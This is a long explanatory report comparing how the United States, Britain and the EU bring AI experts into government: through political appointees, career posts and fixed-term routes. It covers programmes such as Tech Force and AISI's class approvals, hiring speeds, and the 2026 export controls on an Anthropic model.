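# Political appointees and career civil servants as channels for AI expertise into government

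## By what routes does an AI expert enter government?

Governments fill their upper ranks mainly with political appointees and career officials. The political leadership chooses appointees, who normally leave when it does. Career officials are civil servants who win their jobs on merit and expect to keep them when the government changes. The United States fills thousands of posts with political appointees, while Britain and the European Union rely, in principle, on career officials.

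Political appointment and the career civil service both long predate the need to hire people who understand advanced AI. Many of those people work for the companies whose models a government wants to examine, and few want a permanent job in a ministry. So governments also use a third route, the term appointment, which is a post with a fixed end date that a department usually fills outside the normal civil service competition.

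### Testing, rule-making and advice

"AI expertise" covers very different jobs. Some experts test models, which in the United States they do at a Commerce Department unit that began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and took the name CAISSI in 2026. When CAISI recruited staff in December 2025, it wanted software engineers and AI researchers, but also biologists and computer security specialists, because much of the work is measuring how much a model could help someone attack a computer network or design a dangerous molecule. AI companies submit their models voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work.

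Other experts design rules. CAISI has advertised for a social scientist to manage its partnerships with AI labs and deliver voluntary technical guidelines. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. According to the recruitment notice in the European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026), staff of the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act for general-purpose models, write the evaluation methods used under it and can order a company to correct a model or pay a fine.

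People who advise leaders need not be technical. In October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a lawyer by training, as "AI czar". The same month the White House was planning to bring over three senior CAISI officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report from The Information. They would answer to the president's science adviser and to the national cyber director. If the plan goes ahead, people who now run a testing centre will work much closer to the advisers, so the same expert can do more than one of these jobs within a few years.

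### Why merit replaced patronage

For much of the nineteenth century, Americans needed party ties or personal connections to get a federal job. In 1881 a man who thought President Garfield owed him a post shot the president, and in 1883 Congress passed the Pendleton Act. The Act created the competitive service, in which applicants compete openly and agencies compare their qualifications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*.

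Britain had started earlier, in 1854, when two officials, Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, reported to the government that patronage was filling its offices with idle and incapable people and recommended hiring by examination. The government set up a Civil Service Commission in 1855, and open competition became the general rule in 1870. Parliament did not write the principle into law until 2010.

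The reformers wanted competent staff who would outlast the minister. This has led to a continuing dispute over who makes policy. In *How is a political appointee different from a career federal employee?* (Joseph, 2025), Tevi Troy, a former George W. Bush administration official, says that career staff "are not supposed to set policy" and that the Trump administration believes some of the most senior ones were doing so.

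### The American routes

American presidents can make more than 4,000 political appointments, while most countries have a few dozen to a few hundred, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*. The Partnership is a non-profit organisation that studies the federal workforce and argues for fewer appointees. The legal framework comes from the Constitution's Appointments Clause and Title 5 of the US Code, much of which dates from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978.

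The highest-level posts require Senate confirmation. They include cabinet secretaries, ambassadors, general counsels, and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who is usually the president's main adviser on AI research. The president nominates these officials and can dismiss most of them at will. A precise count of the posts is hard to find. The Partnership for Public Service's *Political Appointee Tracker* lists more than 1,300. The political scientist David Lewis lists 1,340, but many of these jobs have been empty for years and recent administrations have filled slightly more than 1,200, according to the Center for Presidential Transition's *Presidential appointments are hard to track and growing*.

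Below them sits the Senior Executive Service (SES), the managers who run most large federal programmes. Most are career officials, but an agency head may also appoint non-career executives without competition if the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, approves each one. In practice the White House personnel office chooses them, with varying degrees of consultation. The agency can remove a non-career executive at any time, for a change of policy or a loss of confidence, and the executive cannot appeal. OPM's *Position Descriptions* gives the legal ceiling on non-career executives as 10 per cent of SES positions across the government and, generally, 25 per cent within one agency.

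The 10 per cent cap on non-career executives applies to the positions OPM has allotted, not to filled ones. OPM gives the allotment as 10,747, which would permit more than 1,000 non-career executives. In July 2026 there were 841, alongside 5,758 career executives and 48 on limited terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment* (2026). Political appointees therefore held nearly 13 per cent of the filled posts without breaching the cap.

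Schedule C is the route for aides such as confidential assistants, policy advisers and chiefs of staff, mostly at or below the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. OPM authorises each position separately, on the basis that the work involves making policy recommendations or needs someone in sympathy with the official it serves. Agencies fill these posts without competition and can dismiss the people in them at any time. Each position disappears when its holder leaves. An AI adviser to a cabinet secretary would typically enter this way. The Partnership for Public Service counted 1,835 people in Schedule C at the end of January 2026, the most in at least 40 years, and no law caps the number.

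Two smaller political categories are presidential appointments that don't need Senate approval and Schedule G. About a third of the posts in the first category are in the president's executive office, where White House policy staff work. Schedule G dates from July 2025 and covers policy-making and policy-advocating jobs that normally change hands with the presidency. The administration had put 25 officials in it by October 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Appointments off the books* (2026). Schedule G has no formal regulation of its own yet. *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that OPM responded to this complaint by saying that an executive order created the category and that the agency has issued guidance on it.

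"Special government employee" is a legal status under the ethics laws that people can hold in several kinds of job. It applies to someone who does temporary work for the government, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any period of 365. Congress created the status because it wanted some conflict-of-interest rules for outside advisers but believed that experts would refuse to serve if they had to give up their private careers, according to the Office of Government Ethics in *Special Government Employees*. An agency or the White House picks the person, and the appointment ends when the days run out, or earlier if the official in charge decides so. The status lets an AI executive or investor advise on policy without leaving the industry, which makes it attractive but can also create conflicts of interest.

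Most federal staff hold career posts, and the ordinary way in is slow and formal by design. OPM or the agency scores applicants out of 100. Those who score 70 or more go on a list, and the hiring official sees enough names from the top to consider at least three people for each job. A new recruit spends a year on probation and gains full career status after three years. After probation, the agency needs a reason to remove them and must give 30 days' written notice and time to reply. If they appeal, the agency must prove the alleged conduct and show that the conduct harms the service and that the penalty is reasonable. About 8,000 career posts with influence on policy have been outside these protections since June 2026, when the president moved them into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. OPM still classes them as career rather than political jobs.

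Term posts resemble career posts but end automatically on a set date. Under *Temporary and Term Employment* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, an agency may hire for more than one year and up to four when it does not need someone permanently, for example because of a project, an unusual workload or uncertain future funding. Since 2022 the limit has been ten years for certain scientific and technical occupations, including information technology. However well they perform, term employees do not gain "competitive status", which would give them an easier route to a permanent federal job. Agencies can also use Schedule A(r), a version for exchanges with industry and the professions that runs from one to four years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Options for Federal Managers* (2023) lists it among the options.

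The last American route is a loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets a federal agency borrow someone from a university, a state, local or tribal government, a federally funded research centre or certain non-profit organisations. The agency and the home institution agree on the person and sign a contract. According to the eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)*, the loan lasts up to two years, with up to two more by agreement, and either institution can end it at any time. It also ends if the person leaves the home employer. Agencies mostly use these loans to get technical or subject expertise without the usual hiring process, as the Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* describes. Companies are not eligible to lend staff, so this route is open to a machine-learning professor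 but not to an engineer at OpenAI or Google.

### The British routes

In Britain, section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 makes selection "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition" the general rule for the civil service. Departments run their own competitions for most jobs. For senior ones, a member of the independent Civil Service Commission chairs the recruitment from start to finish. Successful candidates become permanent officials and serve whichever party governs until they resign, retire, are made redundant or are dismissed for a reason.

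Special advisers hold the openly political posts. A minister chooses them personally, the prime minister approves, and the Act exempts them from the merit rule. They count as temporary civil servants but do not have to be impartial. Their job ends when the minister leaves office or, at the latest, the day after the next general election. The Cabinet Office publishes their names every year, and in recent years there have been a little over a hundred. The civil service has just over half a million people, so roughly one in 4,000 or 5,000 is a special adviser, compared with about one in 500 for political appointees in the United States.

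The comparison slightly understates the number of political posts in Britain because it leaves out about a hundred ministers who sit in Parliament and do jobs that in Washington would go to Senate-confirmed appointees. Even with them included, the American total is many times larger, and the gap is widest among aides and middle-ranking managers.

Appointment by exception is Britain's form of term appointment. Under section 12 of the Act, the Commission can excuse a department from open competition where the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission recognises ten kinds of exception, among them temporary appointments, secondments from other employers and "highly specialist skills". For a job below director level, at a salary below the director minimum, the department decides alone and can normally appoint for up to two years. More senior or better-paid appointments need the Commission's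 approval first. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) reports that 6,977 of the 98,328 people who joined the civil service in 2023/24, about 7 per cent, came in by exception. That total includes summer interns and recruits from schemes for people with convictions, so it is a poor guide to how many experts came in this way.

People who enter by exception must follow the same code of impartiality as permanent officials, but a former party worker or donor can still become a civil servant. The department, as employer, does the background checks. The Commission carried out its 2024 review because several recent appointments had attracted public attention. It found departments' procedures largely satisfactory, though some had asked for the full two years without explaining why they could not hold a competition sooner.

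### The European Union's routes

The EU's staff law dates from 1962. The Staff Regulations cover permanent officials, and the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants cover everyone on a contract. Officials enter through open competitions that the European Personnel Selection Office runs for all the institutions. Those who pass go on a reserve list, and departments with vacancies pick from it. The post becomes permanent after probation.

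The European Commission has two kinds of contract staff. Temporary agents fill vacant positions for a set time or do highly specialised work, commonly for up to six years. Contract agents add capacity where too few officials have the right specialism, or do administrative and manual tasks. Candidates for contract agent posts at the AI Office register in a permanently open database and take a test, and units that are hiring search the database and interview people from it. The first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can renew it up to a total of six years in posts of this type. Candidates must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one official language and a working knowledge of another, which excludes many of the world's AI researchers.

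National governments also lend staff to the European Commission. A seconded national expert stays on the payroll of a ministry or agency at home, works under the Commission's direction and usually returns within four years. The home government has to agree to the secondment, and it can have its own reasons for wanting one of its staff there.

Political appointments in the strict sense are confined to the private offices of the 27 commissioners, known in Brussels as cabinets. Each commissioner picks the members, within limits the Commission president sets. Some are career officials on leave from their departments, who go back afterwards. Others come from outside on contracts that end when the commissioner leaves office, normally after five years. An ordinary cabinet has around half a dozen policy advisers and the president's has more, so the total is probably between 150 and 250.

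### France and Germany

France and Germany both have strong career services but allow political discretion near the top. French officials enter by competitive examination and belong to a corps for life. One of the technical corps, the Corps des mines, takes many of its engineers from the École polytechnique and moves them through ministries, regulators and state companies, which gives France a permanent channel for scientific talent that Britain and the United States lack. A French minister also has a private office, whose members leave with the minister, and the government can replace the holders of several hundred senior posts at its discretion. In Germany the constitution requires selection by aptitude, qualifications and performance, and a *Beamter* (a career official with special legal status) normally serves for life. However, a minister can have a small class of "political officials"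 sent into temporary retirement at any time, on a pension and without giving a reason. These are chiefly state secretaries and heads of ministry divisions, and unlike most American appointees, they are usually career officials themselves. An AI engineer in a German ministry would more likely be an ordinary employee under a collective agreement than a *Beamter*.

### The routes side by side

| Route | Who chooses | How long | What ends it |
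|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| Senate-confirmed post | President, with the Senate's consent | Usually open | Dismissal or a new administration |
| Non-career senior executive | Agency head and White House; OPM approves | Open | Dismissal or a new administration |
| Schedule C aide | Agency head and White House; OPM authorises the post | Open | Dismissal or a new administration |
| Special government employee | Agency or White House | 130 days in any 365 | The day limit, or earlier release |
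| Career post | Agency, by competition | Permanent | Resignation, retirement, layoff or removal for cause |
| Term post | Agency, sometimes by direct hire | Over 1 year and up to 4 (10 in some fields) | Expiry |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act loan | Agency and home institution | 2 years, plus 2 | Either institution, or leaving the home employer |
| **Britain** | | | |
| Permanent official | Department, by competition | Permanent | Resignation, retirement, redundancy or dismissal |
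| Special adviser | Minister; prime minister approves | As long as the minister | Minister's exit or a general election |
| Appointment by exception | Department, or the Commission for senior posts | Normally up to 2 years | Expiry |
| **European Union** | | | |
| Official | Institution, from a competition list | Permanent | Resignation, retirement or dismissal |
| Temporary agent | Institution | Commonly up to 6 years | Expiry |
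| Contract agent | Recruiting unit, from a database | 1 year, renewable up to 6 | Expiry |
| Seconded national expert | Home government and Commission | Usually up to 4 years | End of the loan |
| Member of a private office | Commissioner | Up to 5 years | Commissioner's exit |

Technical AI staff often enter government on fixed-term appointments. CAISI's vacancy notices for its Frontier Assessment and Agent Security teams both use direct-hire authority, which is available to agencies where candidates are in severely short supply. All applicants who meet the minimum qualifications are referred to the hiring official without scoring or ranking, and the appointment can run for up to four years without further competition. The jobs carry an information technology code, and the general federal rules would allow ten years for that group, so the four-year limit looks like a choice. In Britain,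 the Commission's own example of a secondment is an engineer who knew how to run untrusted code safely inside a sealed-off system, a skill that is very important for testing AI agents. The department had no one with that skill and could not match industry salaries. The EU's AI Office advertised its first technology specialist jobs in 2024 as contract agent posts. Job notices show the terms on offer but not how many people serve on them, so the exact share of AI staff on fixed terms is uncertain in all three places.

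## Which route brings AI experts in fastest?

Governments like fixed-term posts for AI staff partly because they can fill them faster than permanent ones. How much time they save depends on where the counting starts. A government first has to find the money and legal authority to create the post, then advertise it and get an offer accepted, and then complete background checks and paperwork before the person can start work. A rule that shortens one of these stages may not shorten the others. Officials can also report far more progress if they count accepted offers instead of people who have started work.

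### The ordinary American pace

In the 2024 fiscal year, the US government took 101 days on average to bring in a new employee. OPM still used that figure as its baseline in *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026), which set a target of 80 days. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024), 55 of the 101 days pass between the request to hire and the accepted offer, and 46 between the offer and the first day at work. Background and security checks explain much of the wait after the offer. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, puts them at 30 to 90 days, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Insights from my conversation with Scott Kupor* (2026). The 101 days don't include the time an agency spends finding money for the post.

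The average is only a rough guide to AI hiring, because it covers every kind of federal job and OPM acknowledges in its *FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) that it lacks complete and reliable data on hiring across the government. Hiring for IT management posts is a closer comparison. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, took an average of 105 days to hire for these posts in fiscal 2024, about 11 days more than the goal on OPM's dashboard, according to FedScoop's *IT hiring at GAO lags watchdog's own timeframes, OIG finds*.

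GAO's personnel office attributed its slow hiring to interview panels with subject experts and sometimes several rounds of interviews. The delay is not obviously a fault, because an agency needs time to find out whether a candidate can evaluate an AI model. By contrast, the Federation of American Scientists found that agencies relied solely on a résumé review and a self-assessment questionnaire for 90 per cent of competitive job announcements open to the public.

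Slow hiring does lose people, though, because candidates take other jobs while they wait. Jennifer Anastasoff runs the Tech Talent Project, which tries to bring technologists into government and has heard from about 11,000 who are interested. In November 2026, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, she proposed that public managers test whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months. The official average for federal agencies is about six weeks longer than that.

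### From the AI Talent Surge to Tech Force

The Biden administration made the first large American attempt to hire AI specialists as a group. The AI Talent Surge grew out of the president's October 2023 executive order on AI and had hired around 250 people by October 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. That is about 21 a month. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration then shrank the federal workforce. Between his taking office and May 2026, the government lost more than 16,500 IT workers, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026).

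In December 2025 OPM launched Tech Force, which aimed to hire 1,000 technologists, mostly early-career software and data engineers, for two-year jobs. About 40 companies agreed to help with training or to lend managers. Tech Force pays $150,000 to $200,000, at one of the highest grades on the ordinary federal scale. The US Digital Corps, an older program for similar recruits, starts its fellows in Washington at $86,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026).

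On paper, Tech Force removes much of the delay in choosing people. Agencies hire under Schedule A, which lets them skip scoring and ranking applicants. OPM tests and screens the candidates once and sends every participating agency the same list, known as a shared certificate. Agencies then only have to interview people and make offers.

Kupor said in December 2025 that the whole cohort might be in place by the end of March. Applications closed on 2 February. OPM released the first two lists of candidates in March, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates for agencies* (2026), and a third in April. The three lists had 717 names in total, based on the counts in FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. By 27 May agencies had hired about 200 of the candidates, but only about ten had started work. The first to start,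 who had graduated from college the year before, joined OPM in early May.

The first Tech Force recruit started about three months after applications closed and nearly five months after the launch. That is no better than the federal average, even though the programme was designed to get round ordinary hiring. The pace later improved. About 60 people were at work in June and about 500, half the original goal, on 17 November, according to *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (Alder, 2026). Between those dates agencies added roughly 90 people a month, about four times the rate of the Talent Surge.

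### What held Tech Force up

Some of the early delay arose because personnel offices did not know whether Tech Force had to give laid-off federal employees the priority they normally have for other federal jobs they are qualified for. It does not, because of the hiring authority OPM chose. Agencies were also unused to hiring from a central list. Kupor, who came to OPM from venture capital, called federal hiring a "heavyweight process".

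Being on a list doesn't guarantee a candidate a job. The Institute for Law & AI points to the Presidential Management Fellows, a program for graduates that the government ended in 2025. There too, OPM vetted the candidates and agencies decided whom to hire, and over ten years about half the finalists got no federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM an $8,000 premium for each finalist they hired, which probably deterred some of them. Tech Force also requires each agency to pay salaries from its own budget. Congress has not had to create the posts, which saves time, but an agency with no spare money can't hire from the list.

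New hires then go through background checks. A security clearance takes an average new hire two to six months or more, depending on its level and on complications such as foreign business ties. The law does not require it to take that long. Agencies can grant an interim clearance, which lets someone start while the investigation continues, but the Institute for Law & AI finds that they use this power unevenly. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had reworked its hiring process for Tech Force and was only reaching background checks at the end of May. Its chief information officer praised the candidates and said he would take 50 to 100 of them if he could. Dawn Zimmer, the Department of Energy's chief information officer, complained in June that onboarding took a long time even after Tech Force had supplied the people.

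Veterans' preference, which gives former members of the armed forces priority for many federal jobs, caused the loudest argument. Pete Waterman runs FedRAMP, the programme that sets security standards for cloud services used by agencies. He wrote on LinkedIn that Tech Force would not let his team look at other candidates until it had made offers to all the veterans, and called the preference "brutally unfair" when taken to that extreme. According to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026), his employer, the General Services Administration, put him on administrative leave, and its head replied that veterans make up about 30 per cent of the agency's workforce and bring it leadership and experience. A Treasury recruiter replied to Waterman that better training for personnel staff would help more than complaining about the law.

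Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service, who has worked on federal hiring reform, takes a position between the two. She once helped run a programme that applied veterans' preference after testing applicants' skills. Veterans still came first, but every candidate in the pool could do the job. If she is right, the problem is mostly that agencies habitually apply the preference at the start, which they could change without a new law. She also thinks the administration's cuts to personnel staff are probably slowing hiring further.

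Waterman's complaint is one manager's account, and there is no count of how many Tech Force offers the preference delayed. The preference can affect only whom an agency chooses and how quickly, so it can't explain why about 190 of the 200 people already hired had not started at the end of May. The checks and paperwork that follow an offer seem to have been the bigger cause of delay at that point.

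### A political post that took seventeen months

Agencies have sometimes cleared political appointees within weeks or even days in urgent cases, so a Schedule C aide can in principle start very quickly. Posts that need Senate confirmation generally take longer to fill.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. NIST's director, Biden appointee Laurie Locascio, stepped down in January 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Trump nominated Arvind Raman, Purdue University's dean of engineering, to replace her in October. The Senate's commerce committee held a hearing in early March 2026 and approved him on 12 March by 16 votes to 12, largely on party lines. The full Senate confirmed him in a package of nominees by 46 to 43, according to Manufacturing Dive. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) dates the confirmation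 to 18 May and his oath to 30 June.

NIST therefore had no confirmed director in office for more than 17 months. The White House took about nine months to name a nominee, which was the longest part of the delay. The Senate took about seven more to confirm the nominee, and another six weeks passed before the director was sworn in. None of the time went on creating the post, which already existed in law and had a salary attached.

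NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had no permanent director for nearly a year and a half, though Craig Burkhardt ran it as acting director throughout. Raman was also new to federal service, according to ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026), and in July he became acting director of CAISI as well.

### How Britain skipped the competition

In 2024, AISI told the Civil Service Commission that the people it wanted to hire were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Open competition, with its published criteria and panels, could not move that fast.

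Appointment by exception offered a faster route. But AISI's technical salaries were probably too high for a department to approve many of its recruits alone, and asking the Commission to approve each person separately would have lost much of the time saved. The Commission instead used "class approval", under which it approves a type of role in advance and AISI then picks the people.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to which AISI belongs, first had to make a business case, in which it argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and that the skills did not exist elsewhere in government. The Commission then let AISI appoint a small number of people, with limits on the kind of role and the selection method, which had to include technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported on how it used the power. The Commission was satisfied, raised the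 number of exceptions the department could make, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. The Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at director level and above.

AISI still tests people thoroughly. A technical applicant sends a CV and a short statement, takes one or two skills assessments such as a coding test, and has two to four interviews, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Class approvals cut the formal steps around the assessment but not the assessment itself, which seems right given how little many American agencies test applicants.

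AISI's method also depends on pay. Its technical staff receive a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which is part of their ordinary pay and can be spent however they like. The allowance lets AISI pay them more than their civil service grade would permit without changing the grades for everyone else. AISI can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while its non-technical staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules.

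None of this helps much with vetting. Not every role needs it, but the standard security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level ten. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to London can therefore start quickly on some AISI projects but may wait years to join others. AISI also doesn't use the fast route for every research job. Its *Workstream Lead* notice, which advertises jobs running research teams at £125,000 to £135,000, is for an ordinary open competition that requires security clearance and offers no visa sponsorship.

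AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It had grown by an average of about 12 people a month, four of them technical, since its launch at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It is hard to tell how much class approvals contributed, because the Commission has not published how many AISI staff came in under them or how many days they save, and the pilot began only after AISI had been running for some months. Money must have mattered too, since AISI started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and could create posts without waiting for a budget round. Ian Hogarth, its chair, credits a design that freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy and let it act like "great startups within government".

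### The AI Office's slower route

The European Commission's competitions for permanent officials are poorly suited to the AI Office. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2020 that the EU's selection process worked well enough for recruiting large numbers of generalists but poorly for small groups of specialists. The AI Office has therefore relied on contract agents for its technical staff, and issued a new call for them in 2026 (European Commission, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026).

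The call covers about 40 jobs over the whole of 2027, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. Applicants had to register in the permanent database for contract agents and also fill in a form by 8 September 2026. Besides the usual citizenship and language conditions, they must have met any military service obligations and supply character references. When a vacancy arises, the AI Office searches the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview, or both. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. Those who are hired will investigate the largest AI companies in the world on the standard renewable one-year contract, in a legal category called "contract staff for auxiliary tasks".

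Someone who applied on the last day will wait nearly four months for the earliest of these jobs and up to 15 months for the latest. The jobs are not certain either, because they depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment. Creating the posts is the slow stage here, and changing the selection rules would not speed it up.

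The AI Office's pay makes the wait harder to accept. Its vacancies in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector. The EU's pay scales are rigid, and the AI Office has no equivalent of AISI's allowance. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk non-profit, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while their applications were being processed. At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025, though at least one AISI researcher had earlier made the opposite move.

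Citizenship rules narrow the field further. EU institutions can hire non-EU citizens under certain conditions, but the Commission has reason to be wary of doing so. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from President Macron. Officials also feel pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thinks this is an unwritten political wish rather than a fixed rule. Many Europeans who would qualify have moved to the United States or prefer London or Paris to Brussels.

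Filling a single senior post can take many months. The European Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser on AI in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications, as Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The post was still empty in September 2025, nine months after applications closed and a month after the rules on general-purpose models took effect. By the summer of 2026 Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, held what appears to be the same job, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Brussels, using a merit process, and Washington, using a political one, both had trouble putting a senior scientist in place.

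The AI Office has grown nonetheless. It had about 100 staff in May 2025 and more than 125 in September, when it planned to add 35 more by the end of the year. It missed that target. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff. More than 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. That unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them in mid-2026. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, has argued that the two units need at least 200. If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, they will have about 110.

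National governments in Europe have found other ways to get expertise quickly. In 2020, for example, France set up the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN), a team of data scientists and engineers that regulators and ministries can call on to examine a digital platform or an algorithm. A regulator that uses this team does not have to create a post, run a recruitment competition or wait for a new hire to start. However, the team is small and has to divide its time among its clients.

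### Hires per month

The rates below are each programme's numbers divided by the months it took. The AISI and AI Office figures count only staff in post, so they leave out anyone who joined and then left.

| Programme | What the number counts | Period | Number | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Talent Surge | People hired | October 2023 to October 2024 | About 250 | About 21 |
| Tech Force | People at work | December 2025 to November 2026 | About 500 | About 45 |
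| AISI, all staff | Staff in post | November 2023 to August 2025 | About 250 | About 12 |
| AISI, technical staff | Staff in post | November 2023 to August 2025 | About 90 | About 4 |
| AI Office, all staff | Growth in staff | About a year from May 2025 | About 40 | About 3 |
| AI Office, 2026 call | Planned jobs | 2027 | About 40 | About 3 |

Tech Force looks like clearly the fastest route, but the ranking depends heavily on whether one counts hires or people who have started work. By the end of May 2026, Tech Force had averaged about 37 hires a month since its launch, but only about two people a month had started work. The Talent Surge total counts hires, so the fairest comparison would use Tech Force's hiring figure.

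Employer size matters too. Tech Force recruits for agencies across the whole US government, while AISI and the AI Office are single organisations with a few hundred staff at most. At 12 people a month, AISI grew from almost nothing into an institution in under two years. The AI Office's total may also include people who moved from existing Commission units when it opened in 2024. They brought useful knowledge of EU law, but moving them does not count as recruitment. The table avoids most of this problem by starting from May 2025.

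Above all, the programmes hire for different work. Tech Force exists mainly to modernise the government's ageing computer systems and spread the use of AI within agencies. Kupor planned to have some of his own recruits look for fraud in federal health insurance. Few people in these jobs will ever test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. For expertise on AI risk, a better comparison is between AISI's technical staff, who grew by about four a month, and the AI Office's safety unit, which reached a little over 40 people in about two years, or fewer than two a month. On that measure, Britain's exceptions, with the money and openness to foreigners that came with them, brought in staff more than twice as fast as the EU's contracts.

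Tech Force could do more about AI risk if its managers wanted it to. The Institute for Law & AI has suggested adding the evaluation and monitoring of AI models to Tech Force's projects, arguing that work so close to national security would attract strong candidates who can't easily find it in industry. Kupor said in November 2026 that OPM would add more recruitment drives for particular departments, like the NASA Force it launched with the space agency in March. A similar drive for CAISI would give the United States a quick way to hire people to test models, though they would still have to wait for their clearances.

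## What does a political appointee add, and at what cost?

An engineer at CAISI can find that a model helps people break into computer networks, but cannot make the White House or the model's developer do anything about it. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Defenders of political appointment usually start from this difficulty of getting a government to act on what its experts know.

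### The case for appointees

A president has little time and relies on people he already trusts. A career scientist's warning has to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department before it reaches him, and an official at any level can delay it or hold it back. An adviser he chose himself can raise it with him the same day. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1985 that voters hold presidents responsible for the performance of the whole government, so presidents reasonably want officials who are responsive to them as well as competent.

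Appointees also hold most of the legal power. Congress gives the commerce secretary authority over exports, for example, so the secretary can order what a career official can only recommend. Once in post, an appointee can direct an existing agency without first recruiting a new team.

The accountability argument for political appointees seems to me the hardest to answer. If the government blocks an AI model, it deprives customers of a product and a company of revenue to reduce a risk that nobody can measure well. Experts can estimate the risk, but their expertise does not settle how much of it a country should accept. Voters can punish a president whose appointees get that judgement wrong, but they cannot hold career officials accountable in the same way.

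### The export controls on Anthropic

In June 2026 the Trump administration used this authority on Anthropic. Officials had approved the company's list of 111 organisations due to receive early access to Mythos, its newest model. About 50 more then received access, and officials waited days for their names. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. When Amazon reported a security vulnerability in Anthropic's latest release, officials asked President Trump to authorise export controls. Anthropic had to withdraw the model three days after it became widely available, according to *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report in The Spokesman-Review. A person close to the company disputed parts of this account and said the administration had first threatened export controls that same Friday.

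Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. No career official could have signed it, and the administration needed no new law. This gives defenders of political appointments a good example of access, authority and speed.

The same episode reflects less well on how appointees use expertise. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision. The people with influence were the president's chief of staff, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and David Sacks, who had already left his White House job. Bessent has no responsibility for testing AI, yet Amazon took its concerns to him. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought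 the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough.

CAISI's results on the model are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the officials overruled the testers, agreed with them or ignored them. But an appointee's access to the president plainly did not bring the technical staff's findings with it.

### The White House AI leads

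Trump has had two "AI czars", an informal title, with no legal powers of its own, for a White House official who coordinates policy across departments. The first was Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor whom Trump named in December 2024 to advise on AI and cryptocurrency. He worked as a special government employee and kept ties to his investment firm, which raised questions about conflicts of interest. Sriram Krishnan, another venture capitalist, was the senior adviser on AI policy. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), their expertise was in technology investment rather than the technical evaluation of models.

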